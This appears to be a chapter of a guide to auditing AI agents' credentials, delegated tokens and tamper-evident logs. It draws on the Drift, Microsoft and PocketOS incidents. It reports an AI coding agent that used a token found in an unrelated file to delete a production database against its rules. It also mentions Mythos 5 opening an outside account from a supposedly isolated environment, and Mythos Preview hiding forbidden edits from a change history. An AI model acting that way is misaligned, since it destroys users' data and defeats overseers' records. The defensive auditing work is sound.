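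Whether a scanner finds a credential still depends on the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports that the open-source scanner Gitleaks missed a credential when it was followed by any of eight characters, out of sixteen that commonly follow one in real code. TruffleHog, another scanner, found 67% of credentials that stood alone in a file and 83% in a realistic settings file. It found no Amazon cloud keys on their own, but found all of them when the matching secret key was beside them. Running both tools is worthwhile because they fail in different circumstances. Either might still miss the clerk's login for the supplier portal, because an ordinary password has no distinctive format, so someone also has to read the agent's settings.

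The scan should cover the machine where the agent runs as well as the firm's code, including old versions of files kept in the repository. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that these scripts inherit the credential stores of the machine they run on, which is one reason to scan it. A skill that an employee installs to tidy spreadsheets may be able to read every key in those stores.

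Network logs and bills can reveal services missing from all the other lists. The logs show which outside services the firm's machines contact, and invoices and card statements show which ones it pays for. But encryption usually hides which account the agent used, an agent on a supplier's computers produces no traffic on the firm's network, and free accounts produce no bills. If the agent may have opened accounts itself, its mailbox is worth searching for welcome messages and requests to confirm an email address. This search will miss accounts that the agent registered with an outside address, as Mythos 5 did.

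### Suppliers' lists and the Drift theft

Each supplier should be able to tell the distributor which credentials it holds for the distributor's systems. The theft from Drift in August 2025 shows how important this information can be, and how incomplete a supplier's first answer may be.

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate the theft of these tokens. An attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, and then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used them to copy data from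 customers' Salesforce systems. The chat agent's language model played no part in this, and the tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if they had belonged to an ordinary program.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues, writing for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), conclude that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting Salesforce records, the attacker searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. One forgotten connection could therefore give an attacker access to several others.

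On 20 August, Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce and asked administrators to log in again. It told customers who did not use Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft mentioned a security issue but did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. In a later notice, Salesloft described the theft and repeated that it affected only customers with the Salesforce connection.

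That was wrong. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues now advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. A customer who relied on the first notice could have believed it was safe for eight days while the attacker held its tokens. Salesforce also widened its response. Its *Security Advisories* show that it announced on 27 August that it had disabled the Drift connection, and a day later that it had disabled all of Salesloft's connections. In September, Salesloft told customers to treat every Drift integration as potentially compromised.

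To respond, customers also needed their own lists of Drift connections. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to another application with an API key had to revoke the key in that application. Drift's settings page listed the connections, but Salesloft then took Drift offline on 5 September, so anyone who had not copied the list by then presumably had to reconstruct it.

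Neither Google's post nor Salesloft's notices give the number of customers affected. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure may include firms that lost nothing. In September, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025), 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, a count that leaves out every victim that kept quiet or did not know.

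Several customers learned more by searching for themselves. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, on 23 August, eleven days after the attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system. Cloudflare searched the text of its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, so support tickets belong on the auditor's list of places to scan. The software company Elastic was not notified that it was affected, but it searched anyway and found one exposed mailbox containing a few messages with credentials that might still have worked.

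The security company Sophos (2025) had not connected its own copy of Drift to Salesforce, but it still had to ask its suppliers whether they had been exposed through theirs. One supplier had not yet answered when Sophos published its advisory. Before an incident, the distributor should ask its suppliers which credentials they hold for its systems and which of those they have passed to other companies.

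### Staff and the AI system itself

Employees can explain why a credential exists, who wanted it and which logins they have lent. Few systems record this information. At the distributor, only the clerk knows how her portal login got into the agent's settings, and she may have forgotten or be afraid of getting into trouble. It helps to ask whether she has ever typed a password into the agent's settings, rather than whether she knows of any unrecorded access. It also helps to promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer. The auditor should talk to the people who build and use agents as well as to the security team. In the 1Password survey, 67% of developers saw gaps in how their company managed agents, compared with 57% of IT and security staff.

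Last, the auditor should ask the agent itself to list every tool, folder and service it can use, as well as the logins it has used. It may name something that nobody else remembered.

Even an agent that conceals nothing cannot prove that the inventory is complete, because it does not know about all of its access. The software around a language model often adds the key to a request after the model has written the request, so the model never sees the key or learns what else it permits. The agent also does not remember what it did in earlier sessions unless it keeps notes. It may list an account that does not exist, since language models sometimes invent plausible details. The auditor should tell the agent not to try any logins while it compiles the list, because it may otherwise use the access she is looking for.

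### What each entry should record

In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Katmor recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, its effective authority and its behaviour in operation. The list comes from a vendor but is reasonable. The firm also needs a separate entry for each credential, because a credential may have several users. Here is the distributor's entry for the accounting key, as the auditor first completes it.

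| Field | What it records | Entry for the accounting key |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The named person who answers for it | Nobody yet; propose the finance director |
| Purpose | The work that requires it | Drafting payments; nightly reports |
| Issuer | The system that created it | The accounting package |
| Holder | Everyone and everything with a copy | Invoice agent; reporting script; others unknown |
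| Scope | The permissions attached to it | Full, including suppliers' bank details |
| Expiry | The date when it stops working | None |
| Last use | The latest recorded request | 2 a.m. today, by the agent or the script |
| How to disable it | The steps, who can take them and what will break | Delete it on the accounting package's key page; both the agent and the reports will stop |

The entry should identify the key by its label or last few characters and never contain the key itself, because anyone who stole the inventory could then use the keys in it. A field can say "unknown" at this stage, which shows the next person what to find out. The scope field holds only the permissions that the issuer lists. Working out everything the key can reach is a separate job. The firm will have to repeat parts of the search as accounts change.

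An unrecorded expiry date can also cause trouble without an attack. A network administrator told 1Password that an agent kept using an expired credential, which caused a major outage that took a long time to trace. If the firm had recorded the credential's holder and expiry date, somebody could have replaced it in time.

### Estimating what the search missed

A long inventory may still be far from complete. The auditor can estimate how much is missing by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

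Suppose the distributor runs two searches. The first checks the systems that issue credentials and finds 300 credentials. The second uses files, network logs and interviews, and finds 200. The auditor compares the lists and finds 150 credentials on both. The first search therefore found three-quarters of the credentials that the second search found. If it also found three-quarters of all the firm's credentials, the firm has 400 in total.

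If two searches find *a* and *b* credentials with *c* in common, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *c*, which here is 300 × 200 / 150 = 400. Together, the searches found 350 different credentials (300 + 200 − 150), so they missed about 50. Chance alone could easily move that number anywhere between about 27 and 73.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a credential on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, the same credentials tend to be easy or hard for both searches to find. The easy ones turn up twice, and the large overlap makes the searches look more thorough than they were. The overall counts could, for example, hide a big difference in how easy keys and passwords are to find.

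| | First search | Second search | On both lists | Estimated total | Found | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and tokens | 200 | 150 | 130 | 231 | 220 | 11 |
| Passwords | 100 | 50 | 20 | 250 | 130 | 120 |
| Calculated together | 300 | 200 | 150 | 400 | 350 | 50 |

Estimating the two groups separately gives a total of about 481 credentials, with 131 unseen instead of 50. It also shows that the auditor should spend her remaining time on passwords. This method cannot account for credentials that neither search could ever find. If suppliers held another 100 that appear in none of the firm's records, the estimate would stay the same and be 100 too low.

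Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one search covered only the vault and the other only code, their lists would share few credentials, and the formula would give an enormous total even if the two searches together had found nearly everything. The estimate also rises if the auditor misses matches. If she doesn't notice that ten of the shared credentials appear under different names on the two lists, the overlap falls to 140 and the estimate rises to 429. She should choose two searches that could each find most kinds of credential, and match entries carefully before counting.

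Two scanners are a poor pair to combine because both look for recognisable patterns, so both tend to miss ordinary passwords. The tests of Gitleaks and TruffleHog do show some differences in what they miss.

The estimate also covers the whole firm, while the auditor cares most about the credentials the agent can use. Borrowed passwords, tokens held by suppliers and accounts that the agent opened itself are hard for either search to find, so they are probably overrepresented among the credentials that both searches missed. She can test for this by asking a colleague to hide a few harmless dummy credentials in such places before the next search. If neither search finds them, the true number of missed credentials is probably well above 50.

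## Working out what each credential can do

The distributor's auditor now has an inventory entry that lists the accounting key's scope as "full", but she needs to know more than that. When people at the firm explain what a credential is for, they may mean its purpose, its written permissions, the permissions actually used or its full reach, and these can differ greatly.

The accounting key is meant to draft payments and produce the nightly reports. Its written permissions cover everything in the accounting package, including suppliers' bank details. The auditor finds from the past year's log that the key has been used only to draft payments, produce reports and make a handful of changes to suppliers' records. If the key exposes other credentials, its reach also includes whatever they open, and neither the written permissions nor the log will show her that.

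The finance director mistook the key's purpose for its permissions. Engineers are more likely to trust the log too much. They compare the permissions granted with those the log shows in use, then remove the unused ones. Removing them is sensible, but the log is a poor guide to risk. A permission that the firm needs once a year to close its accounts looks unused for eleven months, and an agent may use a permission for the first time on any day.

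### Calculating reach

To work out everything the agent can reach, the auditor lists what it can open directly, searches each of those places for further credentials, and adds whatever those credentials open. She then searches the newly added places in the same way, and repeats this until she finds nothing new.

Let *R*₀ be the set of places the agent can open at the start, and let *N*(*R*) be everything that the credentials found in a set *R* would open. Then *R*₁ = *R*₀ ∪ *N*(*R*₀), *R*₂ = *R*₁ ∪ *N*(*R*₁), and so on, where ∪ means "together with". The agent's reach is the first set that the next round doesn't change. The process must end because the firm has a limited number of systems and the auditor needs to search each only once.

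The distributor gave its invoice agent direct permission to read the mailbox for bills, use the accounting package and read files on its own machine. The auditor starts from these permissions, and her findings follow.

| Round | Places newly opened | Credentials found there | Total places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mailbox; accounting package; files on the agent's machine | Password for the courier account, in an old email; clerk's portal login and customer-database password, in settings files | 3 |
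| 1 | Courier account; supplier portal; customer database | Keys to the backup store and the marketing-email service, both in the customer database | 6 |
| 2 | Backup store; marketing-email service | Only older copies of credentials already listed | 8 |

The agent can access eight of these places, including a service that emails every customer in the firm's name. The finance director thought it could access only two.

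Reach describes what an agent could do, even if it is unlikely to do it. The invoice agent doesn't need the backup store to match bills, and it will probably never use it. But an attacker who controlled the agent would look for this kind of path, as the Drift thieves did when they searched stolen customer records for passwords and keys.

The calculation also helps the firm decide what to fix first. If the firm removes the customer-database password from the settings file, the agent loses access to the database, the backup store and the marketing service, and the total falls from eight to five. Deleting the email with the courier password reduces the total by only one.

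The auditor should work out what the agent can reach with all its credentials together, rather than add up what it can reach with each one separately. Suppose the supplier portal sends a one-time code to the invoice mailbox at each login. Logging in then requires both the clerk's password and access to the mailbox, and the agent has both. The auditor should also note what the agent could do in each system it can reach. If it can delete both the customer database and the backups, it could leave the firm with nothing to restore.

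Some access lets its holder obtain new credentials, so searching for the ones someone could already read is not quite enough. Anyone who can read a mailbox can ask a website to send a password-reset link there, so every account registered to the invoice address belongs in the table too. An administrator's credential may let its holder create keys or raise the permissions of existing ones. Attackers used this kind of power against Microsoft in an incident involving an ordinary application rather than an AI agent.

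### Microsoft's forgotten test application

On 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a Russian state-sponsored group had got into its corporate email. The group started in late November by guessing the password of an old account in a test environment, and Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January. On the face of it, a test account should not have led to the company's email.

Six days after the disclosure, Microsoft (2024) explained in guidance for other organisations how the attackers had used the account to reach mailboxes. The account had no second login check. The attackers used it to take over an old test application that still had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. They then created their own applications and used the test application to give these new ones a role with access to mailboxes.

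An auditor who checked only what data the test application could open might have missed the mailboxes, because the attackers reached them through the application's power to grant access to others. She might also have missed the next step. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, further access. The places the attackers entered included some source code repositories and internal systems, according to the same update, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner (2024). Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts. Starting from the test account, the calculation would have taken three rounds to reach the source code, adding first the application, then the mailboxes and then the repositories.

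Microsoft advises organisations to check the privileges of every identity, and to look most closely at identities that are unknown, no longer used, or have rights that do not fit their purpose. This advice applies to agents too. Microsoft also warns that an application with permission to act as a user can open every mailbox in the organisation if someone configures it too broadly. The distributor's auditor should therefore confirm that the contractor's connection covers only the mailbox for bills.

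Microsoft adds that its current policy would require a second login check if the same team set up the test environment today. Old systems often keep the rules that applied when they were built, which is a good reason to work out early what forgotten accounts can reach.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data, using a token that the company had made for managing web domains. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest description in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where a company tries out changes before they go live.

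The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. With a single request, it deleted the production database within nine seconds, apparently along with the backups on the same volume. Crane writes that PocketOS "had no idea" the token could do this and would never have stored it had it known.

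The next morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane, writing on that Saturday, put the deletion on the previous afternoon, a day after a Railway announcement of 23 April.

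In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. He adds that narrower kinds existed, but that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He also concedes that Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately, whereas its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them.

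The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane complains that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. He is wrong about environments, because Railway's developer documentation, *Public API*, describes a project token that works in only one. But he is right about operations. Account, workspace and project tokens cover different amounts of a customer's systems, and none lets the customer allow changes to domains while forbidding deletions. Only OAuth, which Railway offers to outside applications, has permissions that the user approves individually.

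A narrower token might not have saved the database. A writer for The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, went through Railway's process for creating a project token and found no way to set detailed permissions. The writer points out that a project token for changing domains in production could also delete volumes there. If PocketOS kept its domains and its database in the same environment, the narrowest token available for changing domains would still have allowed the deletion. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, dimau later asked for a read-only token to give to an agent. The accepted answer, which came from the community and was not an official notice, was that Railway has none.

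When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken several rules, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. Crane treats this as a confession. The Daily WTF objects that a language model cannot confess, because it only produces a plausible answer from the text it has, which here included the rules.

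Some of the agent's answer is still useful because people can check it. Crane confirms that the rules it listed match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. The agent's guess about staging fits what happened, but it is harder to assess because the only evidence for it is a statement the agent wrote afterwards, when told to explain itself. An investigator can conclude from the deletion request that the agent deleted the volume with that token, but should treat its stated reason as a possibility.

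Railway recovered the data, though Crane did not yet know whether it could when he published his account. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, and that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it came about 30 minutes after the two made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows a message from Crane about the recovery dated Monday 27 April, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through the API. Articles that describe three months of data as lost rely on Crane's first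 post and are out of date.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS for leaving a token in plain text and relying on one company for both its data and its recent backups, which seems fair. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had a "granted" token with full permissions, but Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found the token. Nobody at PocketOS had decided that this agent should be able to delete production data.

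Calculating the agent's reach would have revealed the danger in one round. The agent could read the file, the file contained the token, and the token gave access to the whole Railway account, including the production volume. But whoever did the calculation would have had to find out what the token allowed, rather than rely on why PocketOS had created it.

### Reading, simulating and testing permissions

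Reading a credential's written permissions is the quickest way to find out what it can do, and it covers operations that nobody would think to try. Someone at PocketOS who had looked up Railway's token types could have learned within minutes that an account token can do anything its owner can. To know which operations that includes, they would also have had to look up the owner's permissions, which may grow when the owner joins another workspace.

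Access rules for people may not apply to tokens. Railway lets a company put its staff into access groups, which determine the projects each person can see. Railway warns that a workspace token can open every project regardless of these groups, because it represents the workspace rather than a person, and advises customers to treat it as "equivalent to workspace admin access". An auditor who read only the rules for staff would greatly underestimate what the token can do.

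A written permission also does not describe how the service carries out a request. Before the PocketOS incident, a reader who knew that a token could delete a volume might still have assumed that the dashboard's 48-hour delay applied to deletions made with the token. The written permissions for a database do not list the passwords stored in it, so reading the permissions covers only the first step of the reach calculation.

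A policy simulator helps when several sets of rules apply at once. It is a program that takes an identity's permissions and a hypothetical request, and works out whether the system would allow the request, without sending it. Some large cloud providers supply one. For example, one rule might allow all developers to delete files, while another forbids anyone except administrators from deleting files in the payroll folder. It is easy to make mistakes when combining such rules by hand, and a simulator can check thousands of deletion requests at no risk to the files.

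The result depends on the simulator having complete rules. A simulator usually covers one provider's systems, so it cannot follow a password from a settings file to a different company's service. It can also overstate access, because it will report that the permissions allow a request even if a firewall outside the simulator would block it. Many smaller products, including the distributor's accounting package, have no simulator.

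The auditor's reach table is a simple simulation of the whole firm, and it can understate or overstate the true reach. If she missed a password in the customer database, the true reach is larger than eight places. If the courier company made everyone change their passwords last year, the password in the old email no longer works and the true reach is smaller. She can check that without trying to log in by asking the account's owner when the password last changed.

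Testing is the best way to find out what a system does, as long as a mistake can't do any damage. The auditor sets up a copy of the system with invented data, creates a new credential of the same type, and sends the requests that worry her. At the distributor, she could create a second company in the accounting package, add made-up suppliers, and see whether a full key can change their bank details without anyone's approval.

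A test covers only the requests the tester sends and the route she uses to send them. Before Railway changed its API, someone who tested a deletion in the dashboard would have found it easy to undo, and could have wrongly concluded that a deletion through the API was also easy to undo. The tester also has to read the replies carefully. When Railway's API refuses permission, it still returns the status code 200, which usually means success, and puts the refusal in the text of the reply. A test program that recorded only the code would count every such refusal as access.

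Copies sometimes differ from the originals in important ways. The real accounting package may have an add-on or an old setting that the auditor forgot to reproduce. A copy of the customer database with invented customers will not contain the real keys to the backup store, so a test there can confirm that the agent could read the database but will not show what it could reach with those keys. The auditor has to search the real database for them, preferably by having its administrator run the search and report only where the keys are.

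The copy must also be properly separate from the real system. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it deleted the production database, and Anthropic wrongly believed that the environment in which Mythos 5 opened its PyPI account had no internet access. The auditor should test with a new credential, never a live one. Before trying anything destructive, she should use the new credential to request a harmless record from the real system and check that the request is refused.

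She does not have time to test everything the agent can use. She can read the permissions of every credential, run the complicated ones through a simulator where one exists, and test only those that might move money, delete data or give others access. She tests the accounting key first and finds that, in the test copy, it lets her change a supplier's bank details immediately, without anyone's approval.

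## Telling the AI system's actions from a person's

The auditor now knows what the accounting key can do, but she still can't tell who used it to make the handful of changes in last year's log.

Suppose the distributor starts letting the agent approve small bills on a clerk's behalf. At 14:32, the agent approves $480 for a supplier that turns out not to exist. The entry in the log depends on how the agent accessed the accounting system.

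| Agent's access | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| The clerk's own login | 14:32, clerk, approved payment 2291 |
| A shared service account | 14:32, accounts-service, approved payment 2291 |
| A delegated token | 14:32, invoice-agent for clerk, approved payment 2291 |

The first entry shows only that someone or something used the clerk's login. An investigator will probably conclude that the clerk made the entry, because it looks exactly like one she made herself. The clerk could then be blamed for a payment she never saw. If she did approve it, she could falsely blame the agent, and the log would not show otherwise. The log lacks what security engineers call non-repudiation, which means that whoever did something cannot credibly deny it later. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that agents running under a user's own account undermine non-repudiation.

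The second entry lists a service account that the agent shares with the nightly script. The investigator can read the script and rule it out if it contains no approvals. The action could then have come from the agent or anyone else with the key, and the entry doesn't show whom the agent was working for. Giving the agent its own service account would be an easy improvement, but it still wouldn't identify that person.

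The third entry supports a stronger conclusion. The firm's login system accepted the agent's credential and let the agent act for this clerk, so unless somebody stole the token, the agent approved the payment. The investigator still can't conclude that the clerk saw the bill or wanted the firm to pay it.

### How a delegated token works

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a proposed internet standard usually cited as RFC 8693, defines such tokens and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, a program receives some of a person's rights, and systems that accept its token cannot distinguish the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the person. Impersonation in this sense is not fraud, since the server can issue the token knowingly and limit it to one task or a few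 minutes, but the resulting record shows only the person.

To get a delegated token, the agent needs two others. One is about the clerk, and the firm's authorisation server (the system that issues its tokens) creates it when she logs in. It can contain a field called "may_act", which identifies the agent as a program allowed to act for her. The other is about the agent itself. The agent sends both to the server and specifies which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there. The server checks the two tokens and, if the firm's rules allow, issues a new one. Decoded, it might look like this, with a note after each field:

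```
{
  "iss": "https://login.distributor.example",       // server that issued the token
  "aud": "https://accounting.distributor.example",  // system that should accept it
  "exp": 1794321600,                                // expires 14:40 UTC, 10 November 2026
  "scope": "approve_payment",                       // what it permits
  "sub": "clerk@distributor.example",               // subject: the person represented
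  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent@distributor.example"      // actor: the agent doing the work
  }
}
```

The server normally signs the token, so the agent can't change the names without invalidating the signature. The "sub" field appears twice, and the outer one identifies the clerk. If the accounting package logs only that one, the entry will look the same as if the agent had used her login.

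An auditor should therefore ask to see a decoded token and the log entry it produced, rather than rely on a supplier's statement that its product supports token exchange. The same standard also covers impersonation, and an agent that sends only the clerk's token can only get an impersonation token back. Even when the agent also sends its own token, the server's settings determine whether the new token identifies both the agent and the clerk.

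### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose a bill doesn't match its purchase order, and the invoice agent passes it to a second agent that handles disputes. To look up the order, the dispute agent exchanges the token it received for one that works in the order database. In the new token, the subject is still the clerk. The actor field now identifies the dispute agent, and another actor field nested inside it identifies the invoice agent. In a longer chain, each earlier agent sits one level deeper.

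Otsuka and colleagues are slightly too harsh when they write that OAuth has no mechanism for chains, since this extension can record one. But the order database isn't allowed to act on most of that record. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier agents purely as information. The database therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent handled the task two steps earlier.

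The standard also does not define how servers should preserve and check the chain from one exchange to the next. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this. Without such rules, a server could drop an agent from the chain, and an investigator would see a shorter chain that looked complete.

Permissions should narrow at each handover, which engineers call scope attenuation. For the disputed bill, they might narrow like this.

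| Holder | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Clerk | Read all orders; approve payments up to $5,000; edit suppliers' records |
| Invoice agent | Read all orders; approve payments up to $500 |
| Dispute agent | Read order 7716 |

If *P*₀ is the set of things the clerk may do, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets for the invoice agent and the dispute agent, the rule is *P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂, meaning that each set must fit inside the one before. A server can enforce this by granting the dispute agent *P*₂ = *P*₁ ∩ *T*, the permissions that are in both *P*₁ and its request *T*. If the dispute agent requests access to order 7716 and the right to edit suppliers' records, it gets only access to the order, because the invoice agent never had the right to edit those records.

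Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue a narrower token but do not require it to. An agent can also request too much by accident, because a request that lists several systems and several permissions applies every permission to every system. For example, if the dispute agent needs to read the order database and add a note in the accounting package, a single request for "read" and "edit" on both systems would cover four permissions when the agent needs only two. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each system.

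Narrowing a token restricts only that token. If the dispute agent also has a copy of the full accounting key, it can use the key instead, so the auditor still has to work out what each agent in the chain can access.

South describes two ways to narrow permissions. With token exchange, an agent goes back to the central server at every handover, which takes time. With newer token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. This suits agents spread across several organisations, but the issuer may have no record of a handover. A firm that wants to trace its agents' actions should probably use token exchange despite the delay.

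### What a usable record should hold

A good test for records, suggested in an SC Media commentary, is whether a database query can show which agent acted for which user, on what, and who authorised the action, without a forensic investigation. To pass this test, the distributor might record payment 2291 as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, copy 3, with the model and settings installed on 2 November |
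| Person represented | The clerk |
| Task | Match bill 8841 to an order and pay it |
| Credential | Delegated token ending 7f2c |
| Action | Approve payment 2291, $480 |
| Result | Accepted; money sent at 14:33 |
| Approval | None for this payment; the agent applied the finance director's instruction of 1 October to pay matching bills under $500 |

The model version matters because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an investigator who tests the new model may not see the old behaviour. The copy number is recorded because many copies of one model can run at the same time, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. Without the result, a refused request would look the same as a successful one.

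The approval field is the hardest to get right. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records to clearly distinguish what a human intended from what an agent did. A click on "approve" doesn't always show intent. NIST compares frequent approval requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one without thinking. If the clerk spent 30 seconds on each of 200 bills a day, she would need 100 minutes, and she would soon start clicking faster. The record should include what she saw and when she approved it, so that an investigator can notice forty approvals in one minute.

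Signed approvals can be misleading too. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a general instruction and later signs an approval for the specific purchase. If the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can produce the second approval on the user's behalf. The auditor should check who or what produced each approval.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

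Even if the law doesn't require logs, the firm needs one that the agent can't edit. An early version of Mythos Preview kept forbidden edits out of a change history, and an attacker or insider who controls an agent has a reason to delete entries. The system that receives the agent's requests should write the log and send it to a store for which the agent has no credential. The auditor can use her reach table to check that the agent has no access to that store. The invoice agent can get into the firm's backup store, so if the only copy of the log is there, the agent may be able to change it.

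The firm can also make changes to the log detectable. For each entry *e*ᵢ, the logging program calculates a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *H* is a function that turns any text into a short code and practically never gives two texts the same code. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so if someone alters entry 50, the stored fingerprints from 50 onwards no longer match. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a place the intruder can't reach. This method can't detect actions missing from the log, so the auditor should also compare the approvals in the log with the payments that left the bank.

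An agent's explanation after the event, like the one the PocketOS agent gave, is testimony and does not belong in the log as a record of what happened. Reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, because nobody had yet asked it to explain its actions. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. This is possible for actions, but a secure log of intent can prove only what the agent wrote and when, not that it was true.

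### Where the proposals stand

South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. A checkpoint in front of each service would then read both the person's and the AI agent's identities from the token and log them. The recommendations are not binding, and the paper treats delegation across several agents as a future problem. In March 2026, a subgroup that studies threats to AI identity systems contributed the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026).

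NIST has moved from asking questions to stating principles. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Under them, each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. There should also be a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. The February paper left out outside agents from untrusted sources, so it was of little use to a bank whose customers lend their logins to agents, but the tenets also cover consumer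 uses.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans a detailed practice guide but has not published one, and the NCCoE is still taking comments. An auditor can use the tenets as a checklist, but they appeared in a blog post, and a vendor's claim to comply with them doesn't mean much yet. NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI", so a search for "AI" may miss these documents.

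Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources for their report of April 2026 and found five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- checking that an agent's action matches what the user meant
- holding someone accountable along a chain of agents
- the integrity of an agent's identity
- opaque and poorly enforced governance
- keeping the whole arrangement sustainable in operation

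They argue that more engineering alone will not close any of these gaps. They are probably right about the user's meaning, because no token can carry it, but they seem too pessimistic about delegation chains. A June draft by Prasad and colleagues offers three levels of disclosure, each in a "declared" and a "verified" form. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors in different kinds of token and to show what type of entity each one is. Neither draft is a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, and McGuinness's carried an expiry date of 1 November.

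The SC Media commentary argues that the tools have existed for years and most teams have not configured them, which is nearly the opposite of Otsuka and colleagues' view. The commentary is closer to the truth for a firm like the distributor, but its claim is less true of agents that serve a group. South finds no popular protocol for such agents, and a token with one subject field is a poor fit for a bill that three clerks discussed with the agent in a shared chat.

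### What fuller records cost

A log this detailed is sensitive because it shows how quickly each clerk works, and its task descriptions may contain suppliers' bank details. South warns that the traceability that auditors need would also let companies follow a person from one service to another and build a profile. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal data as possible into tokens, sometimes only a pseudonym. When the agent deals with the courier company, for example, its token could identify the clerk as "user 4471", and only the distributor would be able to match the number to the clerk.

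Inside the firm, the auditor could keep the documents the agent read in a separate store with fewer readers, and delete them sooner than the rest of the log. But an investigator who arrives after the deletion may know what the agent did but not what it had read.

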